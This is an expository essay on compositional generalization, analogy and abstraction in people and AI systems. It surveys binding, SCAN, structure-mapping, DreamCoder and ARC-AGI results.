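A system that combines parts has to represent the parts, the roles they can fill, and which part fills which role. Matching parts to roles is called binding. "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John" contain the same two people and the same two roles (lover and loved), so a list of people and roles can't distinguish them. Using a separate symbol for each pairing, such as "John-as-lover", would distinguish them. But as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, that symbol is no more related to "John-as-loved" than to "has a handle".

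Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. It represents each part and role as a list of numbers, and binds a part to a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. Suppose John is (1, 0), the girl is (0, 1), the lover role is (1, 0) and the loved role is (0, 1). Binding a person to a role then gives a grid with a row for each person, a column for each role and a 1 where that person's row meets that role's column. Adding the grids for a sentence's two pairings gives different totals for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", and the "lover" column of the total gives back the lover. The method works for any parts and roles. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists it among several answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but says it was generally unclear whether any of them succeeded.

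Language models have since learned to bind without anyone designing a method for it. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Inside the model, Alice and France shared one marker, and Bob and Thailand shared another. When the researchers swapped the markers, the model answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok. They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families. It is one of the better candidates for a small, domain-independent part of a reasoning core, because the markers don't depend on what they join.

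The transformer's design probably helps models combine known parts in new ways. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) compare attention to how a computer program fetches data from a memory address. They also note that image-generating models still sometimes fail to bind properties to the right objects.

### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the "jump twice" example into a test called SCAN. Its 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", are made from 13 words, and each has exactly one correct sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation.

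When a random fifth of the commands were held out for testing, the best network got 99.8 percent of them right. In another test, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, but saw the other verbs in every kind of combination. The best network got 1.2 percent of the new "jump" commands right, although "jump" made up about a tenth of its training.

The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3 percent accuracy. Here the network had already seen how the action combines with others, because turning left is also part of commands like "walk left". Even then, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", a mistake that a person who had learned the rules would be unlikely to make.

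Another test used only familiar words but required longer outputs. After training on commands that took up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8 percent right on commands that took 24 to 48.

Accuracy on the remaining "jump" combinations rose to 38.3 percent when training included eight different ones, and to 88.4 percent when it included 32. A learner with the rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x again" would not have needed any of these examples.

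### Practice at composing

Six years later, Lake and Baroni showed in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that the right training could largely fix the "jump" problem. They first tested 25 people on an invented language whose outputs were colored circles. "Dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after it. Participants saw 14 examples and had to work out phrases such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which is blue, green, red, green. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time.

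The researchers then trained a small transformer on 100,000 such languages, each with randomly generated rules. This is a form of meta-learning, or training a system to learn new tasks. Because word meanings changed from one language to the next, the network could not rely on memorizing them and had to infer them from the examples it was given. On the language that people had learned, which was not among the 100,000, the best run was right 82.4 percent of the time. This is close to the human figure partly because the training answers included typical human mistakes at about the human rate. When the network gave its single best answer to each question, it got all of them right.

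A similar method cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test to 0.22 percent, compared with 99.27 percent for an ordinary transformer. But it failed every command in the test of longer outputs, although it had gotten 77.8 percent of longer outputs right on the invented language. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the words and phrases are new. So this network learned to use new words in familiar kinds of structure, but not to compose in general.

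### Knowing a rule and executing it

A system that has learned a rule can still make mistakes when it applies the rule many times. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested the language models of the time on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem. They argued that errors accumulate as a computation takes more steps, whether in sequence or in parallel.

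Multiplication shows why depth is hard. To find the thousands digit of the product of two four-digit numbers, you have to add four products of digits and a carry that depends on all the columns to the right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a network trained in the standard way did not combine all this information.

Reasoning models do much better because they can write out intermediate steps. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), which checked the first 15 significant digits of each answer, GPT-5 got 97.8 percent of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2 percent with minimal reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models can multiply three-digit numbers without written reasoning more than 90 percent of the time, but even frontier models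 can't multiply five-digit numbers this way.

OpenAI's o3-mini solved 91.7 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house and owns which pet. That model dates from January 2025 but still led the official leaderboard in June 2026, so the leaderboard is probably a poor guide to what current models can do. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports 97.9 percent for a model with only 24 billion parameters that translated the clues into a formal problem, which a conventional program then solved. The small model could interpret the puzzles well enough, and the program carried out the solving steps reliably.

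Small error rates compound over many steps. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 196 steps without a mistake only 14 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time, though it may know exactly the same rules in both cases.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a language model running MD5, an algorithm that turns data into a short fingerprint, over a transcript of 196 steps. A single wrong bit spoils the result. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers had the model repeat the basic operations and compared its answers. If three independent attempts are each right 99 percent of the time, the majority is right 99.97 percent of the time, and the chance of completing all 196 steps correctly rises to 94 percent. In practice, errors are not fully independent. The paper cites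 *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) for the finding that a model's earlier outputs, including its mistakes, influence its later steps.

The kind of mistake a model makes can show whether it knows the rule. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examined wrong products from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The larger models' errors were more often exact multiples of ten, up to 100, which is the kind of error a person makes in long multiplication. This is indirect evidence that the larger models were using something like the school method but making mistakes in the steps.

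Models sometimes fail to combine two facts even when they can state each one correctly, so these failures don't depend on long chains of reasoning. For example, a model may correctly name the author of a book and give that author's year of birth, but get the year wrong when the question mentions only the book. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms that this "compositionality gap", which other researchers had found in GPT-3, persists in newer models such as Llama 3.

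### One procedure or several

If composition is a single procedure, a model that learns it in one formal system should be able to use it in another. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with operations on strings of letters, such as reversal. The operations had meaningless names, and the model first learned what each one did. Reinforcement learning on single operations didn't teach it to chain them. But once the training included chains of two, it could also handle longer chains.

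The model's skill at composing then transferred to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). The model had not practiced composing in Countdown, but it already needed the game's basic skills. This transfer is the best evidence here for a shared procedure, though both tasks are small and formal.

A model that knows the parts may still be unable to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. Training on sequences generally improved both skills, while training on single operations did little for sequences. The gap was widest on tasks that required merging separate lines of work at the end. On these tasks, models trained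 on single operations did each operation almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero as it got longer.

How well a model combines known parts depends on the shape of the combination as well as its depth. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learning Countdown mastered balanced expressions, such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3), before deep, lopsided ones. Their performance remained more fragile on right-heavy expressions, such as 8 − (2 × (7 + 3)), than on others of the same depth. A procedure that treated every structure alike shouldn't have this weakness.

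Results also differ by subject. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually struggled to combine them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports much better results in programming and suggests this is because its tasks required joining existing pieces of a simulation, while the mathematics tasks required inventing new steps. Its own models still scored near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

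The general part can also sit outside the network. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model to write short programs that split a long task, send each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combine the answers. After training on short tasks, the system handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Training it to find documents with a similar writing style also made it better at finding analogous mathematics problems. The model on its own improved less in both cases. The splitting program is compact and reusable, but it helps only when the new task divides in a similar way and the model can already do each piece.

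Together, these experiments are better evidence for a few reusable ways of combining parts, such as feeding one result into the next step, than for a single procedure that covers every structure.

### Finding the right combination

A SCAN command specifies which actions to combine and in what order, whereas most real problems specify only the result. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces a test in which a model is given two grids of digits and must find moves that turn one into the other. The moves shift rows and columns or rotate small blocks, so a later move can undo part of an earlier one.

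Their largest transformer solved 79.6 percent of ordinary new puzzles but 55.3 percent of a set with more complicated interactions between moves, and 15.8 percent of the hardest third. When the researchers supplied all but the last move, or limited the interactions, its score returned to roughly the ordinary level. They trained these small networks from scratch, so the scores don't indicate what a frontier model would do. But the scores do distinguish carrying out a combination from finding one, which is a search problem. A six-by-six grid has 86 different moves, so a model that can combine them has about 257 million billion sequences of nine to choose from, and being able to combine moves doesn't make that choice any easier.

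The domain has to supply the parts and the rules for combining them. In SCAN, these are 13 words and a short grammar. In chemistry, they are the elements and the bonds they can form, along with many facts about how one part of a molecule changes the behavior of another. The rules also have exceptions. A brown cow is a cow, but a toy cow isn't, and knowing "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help a learner understand "kick the bucket". A learner entering a new domain may have neither the parts nor the rules, but it may know another domain whose parts are related in a similar way.

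## Analogy and relational reasoning

People often make sense of an unfamiliar domain by comparing it with one they know. Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system, and heat escaping from a house is easier to understand as water leaking from a container. If one procedure produces all such comparisons, it could explain how knowledge from one domain helps in another that looks nothing like it.

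The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter takes this idea furthest in *Presidential Lectures*, arguing that every concept is a bundle of analogies and that thinking consists of leaping from one bundle to another. One of his examples is the word "shadow". A desert behind a mountain range lies in its rain shadow, the green patch under a tree after a snowfall is a snow shadow, and a young swimmer can live in the shadow of her Olympic mother. He admits that he may be claiming too much. His version is also hard to test, because even recognizing a duck as a duck counts as an analogy.

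The psychologist Dedre Gentner makes the narrower claim that drawing an analogy means asserting that a system of relations from one domain also holds in another. This claim is precise enough to implement in a computer program.

### Structure mapping

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separates attributes, which describe one object, from relations, which connect two or more. "The sun is yellow" gives an attribute, and "the planet revolves around the sun" gives a relation. A higher-order relation connects other relations, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it". Her account of the solar system and the atom goes roughly like this:

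1. Pair the objects. The sun goes with the nucleus and a planet goes with an electron.
2. Discard the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. Try to keep the relations. The planet revolves around the sun, so the electron revolves around the nucleus.
4. Among the relations, prefer those that belong to a connected system. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over. Mass, attraction, distance and revolution all depend on one another (if the planet were the more massive, the sun would revolve around it), while temperature plays no part in that system.
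5. Project what is missing. A student who knows only that the nucleus attracts the electron can infer that this attraction makes the electron revolve.

The last step produces guesses, which can be wrong. Physicists later gave up the idea that electrons follow orbits like planets.

Gentner's rules depend only on the form of the knowledge, not its content. Suppose someone who hears that heat is like water knows that a vessel of water may have a lid and that puncturing the vessel makes the water flow out. The second fact is more useful for understanding why a house is cold. The rules select it because a causal relation connects several simpler facts, so they work without a separate instruction to look for causes.

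### The Structure-Mapping Engine and Copycat

Gentner, Kenneth Forbus and Brian Falkenhainer turned the theory into a program called the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) explain how it works in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. SME takes two lists of statements and first pairs statements across them that use the same relation, without checking whether the pairs make sense together. It then requires that each item have only one partner and that the parts of matching statements also match. It merges the surviving pairs into a few overall mappings, scores each one by how deeply connected its relations are, and lists the inferences that follow.

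This procedure is fast because SME builds its mappings up from local matches and doesn't have to try every way of pairing the objects. For two situations with ten objects each, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them.

Copycat, which Hofstadter developed with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, builds its description of a situation while mapping it onto another. It solves letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does aabbcc become?" Changing only the last letter gives aabbcd. But if Copycat groups aabbcc into three pairs, it can change the last pair and produce aabbdd.

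Copycat starts with little more than the letters. It then selects at random from many small procedures to run. Some search for groups and sequences, some generate possible matches between the strings, and others generate a possible rule for the change. Its description of one string therefore depends on the string being compared with it. A "temperature" setting makes its choices more random at first and less random as a good answer takes shape. If Copycat gets stuck, the temperature can rise again, and the program breaks up part of its description and tries another.

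Copycat can also match relations that aren't identical. Its network of concepts, called the Slipnet, records which concepts can stand in for each other. For example, when Copycat compares abc with cba, it can match "next letter" with "previous letter".

### Who encodes the relations

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected to programs that receive ready-made descriptions of the situations they compare. They argued that perception can't be separated from the rest of cognition, even in principle. On this view, a programmer who describes the solar system and the atom in matching terms has already found most of the analogy for the program.

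Forbus and colleagues answered that people had also set the Slipnet's links and weights by hand. Burns (1995), reviewing Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, raised a similar concern about Copycat's small rules, which a designer must write in advance for each program.

SME has also worked on descriptions that other programs produced. Falkenhainer's program Phineas received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water, but had no theory of heat. It found a stored example in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, and used SME to match pressure with temperature. It then proposed a new process, in effect heat flow, and simulated it to test whether it would explain the temperatures. So a separate mapping program can be part of a larger system that builds new descriptions.

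Phineas is a good answer to the claim that perception and mapping are inseparable, but the encoding still matters a lot. In an example from Forbus and colleagues, SME can't match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if "louder" and "bigger" are separate relations. It can match them if both statements use the relation "greater than", applied to loudness in one and size in the other, but whoever chooses that encoding has already found much of the analogy before SME starts.

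Children seem to face the same difficulty. Laura Kotovsky and Gentner found that four-year-olds did no better than chance at matching black-grey-black with big-little-big. They improved after a lot of practice within each dimension, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry.

### The radiation problem

Experimenters give SME both situations in advance, but people usually have to think of a useful comparison themselves. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested how well people do this by asking students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would leave the tumor unharmed. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions.

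Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he divides his army into small groups that converge along different roads. When the experimenters told students that the story might help, 76 percent found at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8 percent of students who read no story.

In another version, the general sends his troops along the same roads to stage an impressive parade. The solution is almost the same, but the problem is much less like the doctor's, and 49 percent of students found the ray solution. The students evidently used more of the story than its solution.

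In a later experiment, students memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they were told was a memory test. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 solved the radiation problem. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, and two of those three gave partial answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well.

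The hint didn't identify the right story or explain how it applied. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that doing better with a hint indicates that people have trouble retrieving the earlier case. The groups were small, but the difference was very large. When Gick and Holyoak removed the irrelevant stories, 43 percent of students found the solution without a hint, and 76 percent had found it by the end.

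Other studies suggested that people tend to retrieve cases that share surface features with the present one, such as the same kinds of objects. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) lists this among the field's main generalizations but notes that researchers later disputed them. Forbus and colleagues consider this tendency a sensible way for memory to work, because things that look alike often behave alike. Their retrieval program runs a quick, crude filter over everything in memory and uses SME only on the few cases that pass.

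A retrieved case can also mislead. Gick and Holyoak asked another group to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 students who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, 10 went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading out the radiation wouldn't work, because the rays would still affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumor.

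### Analogies in language models

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of analogy. One was a new test in which the solver works out the rules behind a grid of digits and fills in the last cell. GPT-3 did better than the average student on the grids and on letter-string problems like Copycat's. On verbal analogies, it did about as well as people or better.

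Students were clearly better than GPT-3 at choosing which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. When the stories involved different characters and objects, GPT-3's choices weren't reliably better than chance. GPT-4 did better in an early test.

The researchers also gave GPT-3 the radiation problem. Given only the problem, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumor. After the fortress story it suggested converging rays, but when two irrelevant stories were added, it suggested the injection again. When the researchers told it to consider the earlier stories, it identified the fortress story as the relevant one and solved the problem. This famous experiment may well have been in GPT-3's training data, but simple recall wouldn't explain why it failed without the hint.

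Mapping was also not enough to solve a problem when GPT-3 had too little knowledge of the domain. One problem involved moving gumballs between bowls with objects such as a cane and a cardboard tube. GPT-3 identified the main correspondences between this problem and a story about a genie moving jewels, but its solutions made no mechanical sense.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, doubted that these tests measured reasoning about new problems, and gave GPT-3 letter strings based on a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved between 2 and 20 letters out of order and also tried alphabets made of symbols. The GPT models did worse on the unfamiliar alphabets. On the story analogies, the models' choices depended on the order of the answers.

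Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models were bad at counting, not at analogy. One of their alphabets contains the sequence k w b f z t and, further on, q a h v g m. Given that q a h v becomes q a h m, a model has to change k w b f in the same way. The last letter moves two places, from v to m, so the answer is k w b t. To find it, the model has to locate letters in an unfamiliar list.

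When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and did about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse than they did. About 46 percent of its remaining errors followed a different but valid rule, as people's errors often do.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the analogies, but weaker evidence that counting had been the obstacle. The prompt in the test without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, while in the other test it could also write out its reasoning, which may have helped in other ways. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in a shuffled alphabet, so they had some ability to work with one. But GPT-4's errors on one type of problem do favor the counting explanation. It got 9 of 10 wrong, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the gap between the letters.

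### Attention heads that track roles

A test score can't show whether a model matches relations or relies on some other cue, so researchers have looked for the mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama3-70B infers abstract rules from examples, focusing on its attention heads, the units that move information from one part of the text to another.

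Suppose a prompt contains "lamp frog lamp" and "tree coin tree", followed by "ship milk". The next word should be "ship", because the first and third words always match. Yang and colleagues found three stages that would handle a pattern like this:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace each word with its role, so that both examples become A B A.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of roles and predict A.
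- In later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that fills role A in the current line, which is "ship".

The middle stage uses only roles, so it works the same way whether the words are about ships or enzymes. Like the markers that bind people to places, these heads are good candidates for a small, domain-independent part of a reasoning core. They are probably not unique to Llama, since *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that symbol abstraction heads also developed in transformers trained from scratch on this kind of task.

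However, "the same word again" is one of the simplest relations, and those that connect the solar system with the atom are far more complex. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examined analogies between real-world concepts and found that models encode the relation between two things, but often have as much trouble applying it to a new case as encoding it.

### How much of this applies to reasoning models

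The low scores on shuffled alphabets come from GPT-3 and GPT-4 and are probably a poor guide to current reasoning models. GPT-4 matched people when it could write out its work and run code, and current models routinely do the first and can often do the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro also kept most of its planning ability when random strings replaced every name. This tested planning rather than analogy, but it makes a general dependence on familiar symbols less likely. The positive results are less dated, since newer models don't overturn the finding that a network trained on text can match relations.

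Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

Less is known about how well models retrieve analogies. GPT-3 kept no memory of particular episodes, so once the fortress story was no longer in its prompt, it returned to the answer it had given before seeing the story. A model can still recall examples from its training, but *Relevant or Random* (2024) found that when models of the time wrote their own examples before solving a problem, the examples' correctness mattered more than their relevance. If analogy were responsible for the benefit, relevance should have mattered more.

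### What the domain must supply

Matching relations is one of the more compact candidates. Gentner's rules fit in a few lines, and SME has applied them to fables, Shakespeare's plays, geometric figures and physics problems. Retrieval can also use a short procedure, but its value depends on what is in memory and on whether the useful case is similar enough to the present one to be retrieved.

The domain has to supply relations in a form that can be matched, and these take up far more space than the rules. Even for its small part of physics, Phineas needed 174 predicates (the terms that state its attributes and relations) and 64 general rules, not counting its library of past examples. A language model still needs relations and cases, but it gets the relations and many of the cases from text, so people don't have to write those by hand.

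Someone who has compared enough cases may be able to describe the relations they share without referring to any particular case. Gentner points out that "the atom is a central force system" conveys much the same relations as "the atom is like the solar system", without mentioning the sun or the planets. To arrive at such a description, the learner also has to create a concept general enough to cover both systems.

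## Forming new abstractions

A new concept is worth adding if defining it once and reusing it makes the total description shorter. Suppose a drawing robot has three commands: F draws a line forward, R turns right, and M moves to a new spot without drawing. Three squares in different places then take 26 symbols:

FRFRFRFR M FRFRFRFR M FRFRFRFR

Giving the square its own name, S, shortens this to:

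S = FRFRFRFR

S M S M S

The definition takes ten symbols, counting the name and the equals sign, and the program takes five, for a total of 15. For a single square, the definition would raise the total from 8 to 11. In general, a pattern of L symbols that occurs n times is worth naming if nL is greater than L + 2 + n. An eight-symbol pattern has to occur at least twice to be worth naming, and a two-symbol pattern at least five times.

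Kolmogorov complexity also measures length, but here the length of each definition is counted once across many problems. Shorter programs are also much easier to find. With three commands, there are about 2.5 trillion sequences of length 26. With S as a fourth command, the same drawing takes only five commands, and there are just 1,024 sequences of that length. However, every new command adds an option at every step, so a library full of rarely used concepts would slow the search down.

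### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that forms concepts this way. It starts with a few basic commands and a set of problems, usually 100 to 200, each with examples of what a solution should do. It then repeats three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve the problems. A neural network, the recognizer, estimates from each problem's examples which commands the solution is likely to use, and the system tries the likeliest programs first.
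2. It looks for parts that its solutions have in common. It adds a part to the library if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. It trains the recognizer on the problems it has solved and on new ones, which it generates by writing random programs with the enlarged library.

The second phase is hard because two programs can share an idea without sharing any obvious piece of text. DreamCoder solved "double every number in the list" and "subtract one from every number in the list" with two clumsy programs. It had to rewrite them before it found the common part, which applies some operation to every item in a list. It could search about 10^14 possible rewritings within minutes by storing their shared pieces only once. The drawing robot would need the same kind of rewriting to turn separate programs for squares and triangles into one program for polygons.

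Concepts also build on each other. In the list problems, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find its largest number, then its nth largest. With that last routine, it took under ten minutes to find a program that sorts a list in five calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the original commands, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

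The method worked in very different domains. In text editing, where a typical problem is to turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", DreamCoder solved 3.7 percent of 108 competition problems before learning and 79.6 percent afterward, with ten minutes per problem. It learned routines for spirals and radial symmetry from drawings, and for arches and staircases from towers of blocks. It solved nearly all the new problems in both domains, while no alternative solved more than 60 percent. The alternatives included versions without the library or the recognizer, and versions that stored whole solutions instead of extracting shared parts.

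In physics, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and some general list operations. After eight cycles, it had learned 93 percent of 60 laws and identities from textbook summaries. In the process, it formed a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. These forces hold together the solar system and the atom, respectively, so the same concept applies to both systems in Rutherford's comparison.

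However, each physics problem consisted of numbers that obeyed a single equation, so someone had already picked out the relevant quantities. The transformer that failed to learn Newton's law from orbits had a harder task because it received only positions.

The procedure for extracting concepts was the same in every domain, but the system built a separate library for each one, and a routine for building arches is no use for editing text. People also chose the starting commands, such as moving a pen or placing a block, and designed the recognizer for images when the problems were pictures. The training problems had to include some easy ones because the system needed to solve some problems before it had any solutions to compress.

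DreamCoder can also learn some of the commands it usually starts with, but this takes a lot of computation. In one test, it began with little more than a 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and 20 introductory exercises. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all the exercises and reinvented most of the list operations it had started with in other tests.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

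In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill with training data, built-in knowledge or brute force. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. By this standard, a program that needs tens of millions of games to master Go isn't very intelligent, even if it plays well.

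Chollet released a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape and give it the color of the dot in the corner. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old rules isn't enough.

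The puzzles assume only "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for concepts that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting, movement and basic geometry. This is meant to keep the comparison fair, since scores are a poor measure of learning if one solver started with much more knowledge than another. But a machine doesn't have these concepts unless its developers build them in or it learns them from data.

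The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems scored below 20 percent on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. The survey also found that most of the puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, and that a program with enough computing power could solve many by brute force. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but usually combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

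Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 percent and a system the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 percent in November 2026.

ARC Prize also runs a contest whose winning programs must be able to run offline, so they cannot call a frontier model over the internet. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score on the contest's hidden puzzles rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026.

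AI systems can therefore infer unfamiliar rules from a handful of examples, at least when the rules combine familiar concepts. How efficiently they learned to do this is much less clear. A frontier model sees only a few examples of each new rule, but it may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) discusses how such knowledge can lead to overfitting. Unlike the benchmark score, Chollet's measure would take all of that experience into account.

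### Small systems that solve the puzzles

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with 7 million weights. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and other much larger models of the time.

TRM has two layers, which it applies repeatedly. It holds the puzzle, its current answer and a scratch memory. It updates the scratch memory several times, uses the result to revise the answer, and continues for up to 16 rounds. In the Sudoku version, each round is equivalent to 42 layers, so 16 rounds are equivalent to 672.

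Only the loop in TRM is general. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and the ARC puzzles, and the best design varied by task. Adding attention cut accuracy on hard Sudokus from 87.4 to 74.7 percent, but the ARC network uses attention.

The loop may not explain TRM's ARC scores either. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer without TRM's loop that scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 after training for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Like TRM, it trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it had to solve, without seeing the test answers.

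CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), uses even less data. It starts from scratch on each puzzle and looks for the shortest description it can find of the grids, which also fills in the missing answer. It scores lower than TRM, but it shows that compression alone can solve some of these puzzles without training on others.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids and doesn't use a neural network. It keeps a population of candidate programs, changes them, and favors those that compress the examples best. It scored 13.33 percent (16 out of 120) on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035.

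These three systems got their knowledge of the puzzles in different ways:

| System | What it trained on | What people built in |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | Example pairs from many ARC puzzles, including the test puzzles, with recolored and rotated copies | The recursive loop, the grid format and a separate learned label for each puzzle |
| CompressARC | Only the puzzle it is solving | A compression method and a network designed for colored grids |
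| AlexNot | No network to train | Evolutionary search, a score for compression, and pattern-matchers for core knowledge |

TRM shows that a network can learn a good deal about these puzzles without billions of weights. At two bytes per weight, it would take up 14 megabytes. Those 14 megabytes include knowledge of colored grids as well as any general method, and the result doesn't show how much space each takes up. The network can't read a contract or predict a chemical reaction, so its size doesn't indicate how large a core for many subjects would have to be. Small networks have since improved. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026.

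The general parts are easier to identify in AlexNot. Searching for programs and preferring short ones would work in any domain with a suitable programming language. AlexNot's pattern-matchers have roughly the same role as DreamCoder's recognizer, except that people wrote them for this kind of puzzle.

Case and Danger also made a version that finds differential equations in noisy measurements from physics, the life sciences and business. This supports the idea that the general part carries over to other kinds of problem, although equations need different building blocks from grids. Case and Danger don't recommend returning to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot did better when combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and together they scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard.

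AlexNot's score of 13.33 percent isn't directly comparable with the contest scores, because developers can study the public puzzles while they work. AlexNot also fails to solve most of the puzzles. A short search procedure with hand-written guidance can do some abstract reasoning with very little computation, but the systems that solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 rely on much more than such a procedure.

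### Whether the world favors certain abstractions

A learner could find good concepts more easily if the world made some of them much more useful than others. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. A liter of air contains about 3 × 10^22 molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but almost none of this detail affects anything far away. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are usually enough to predict how the air will affect its surroundings. Wentworth expects many kinds of learner to settle on the same summaries, including most everyday human concepts, such as "tree".

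If he is right, a reasoning core wouldn't need much built-in preference for particular concepts, because any good method of compression would find roughly the same ones. It would still need enough data from the domain to find them.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one model trains on images and another on text. One way to test this is to find, for each picture in a captioned set, the other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, then check whether a language model also represents the matching captions similarly. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grew as models improved.

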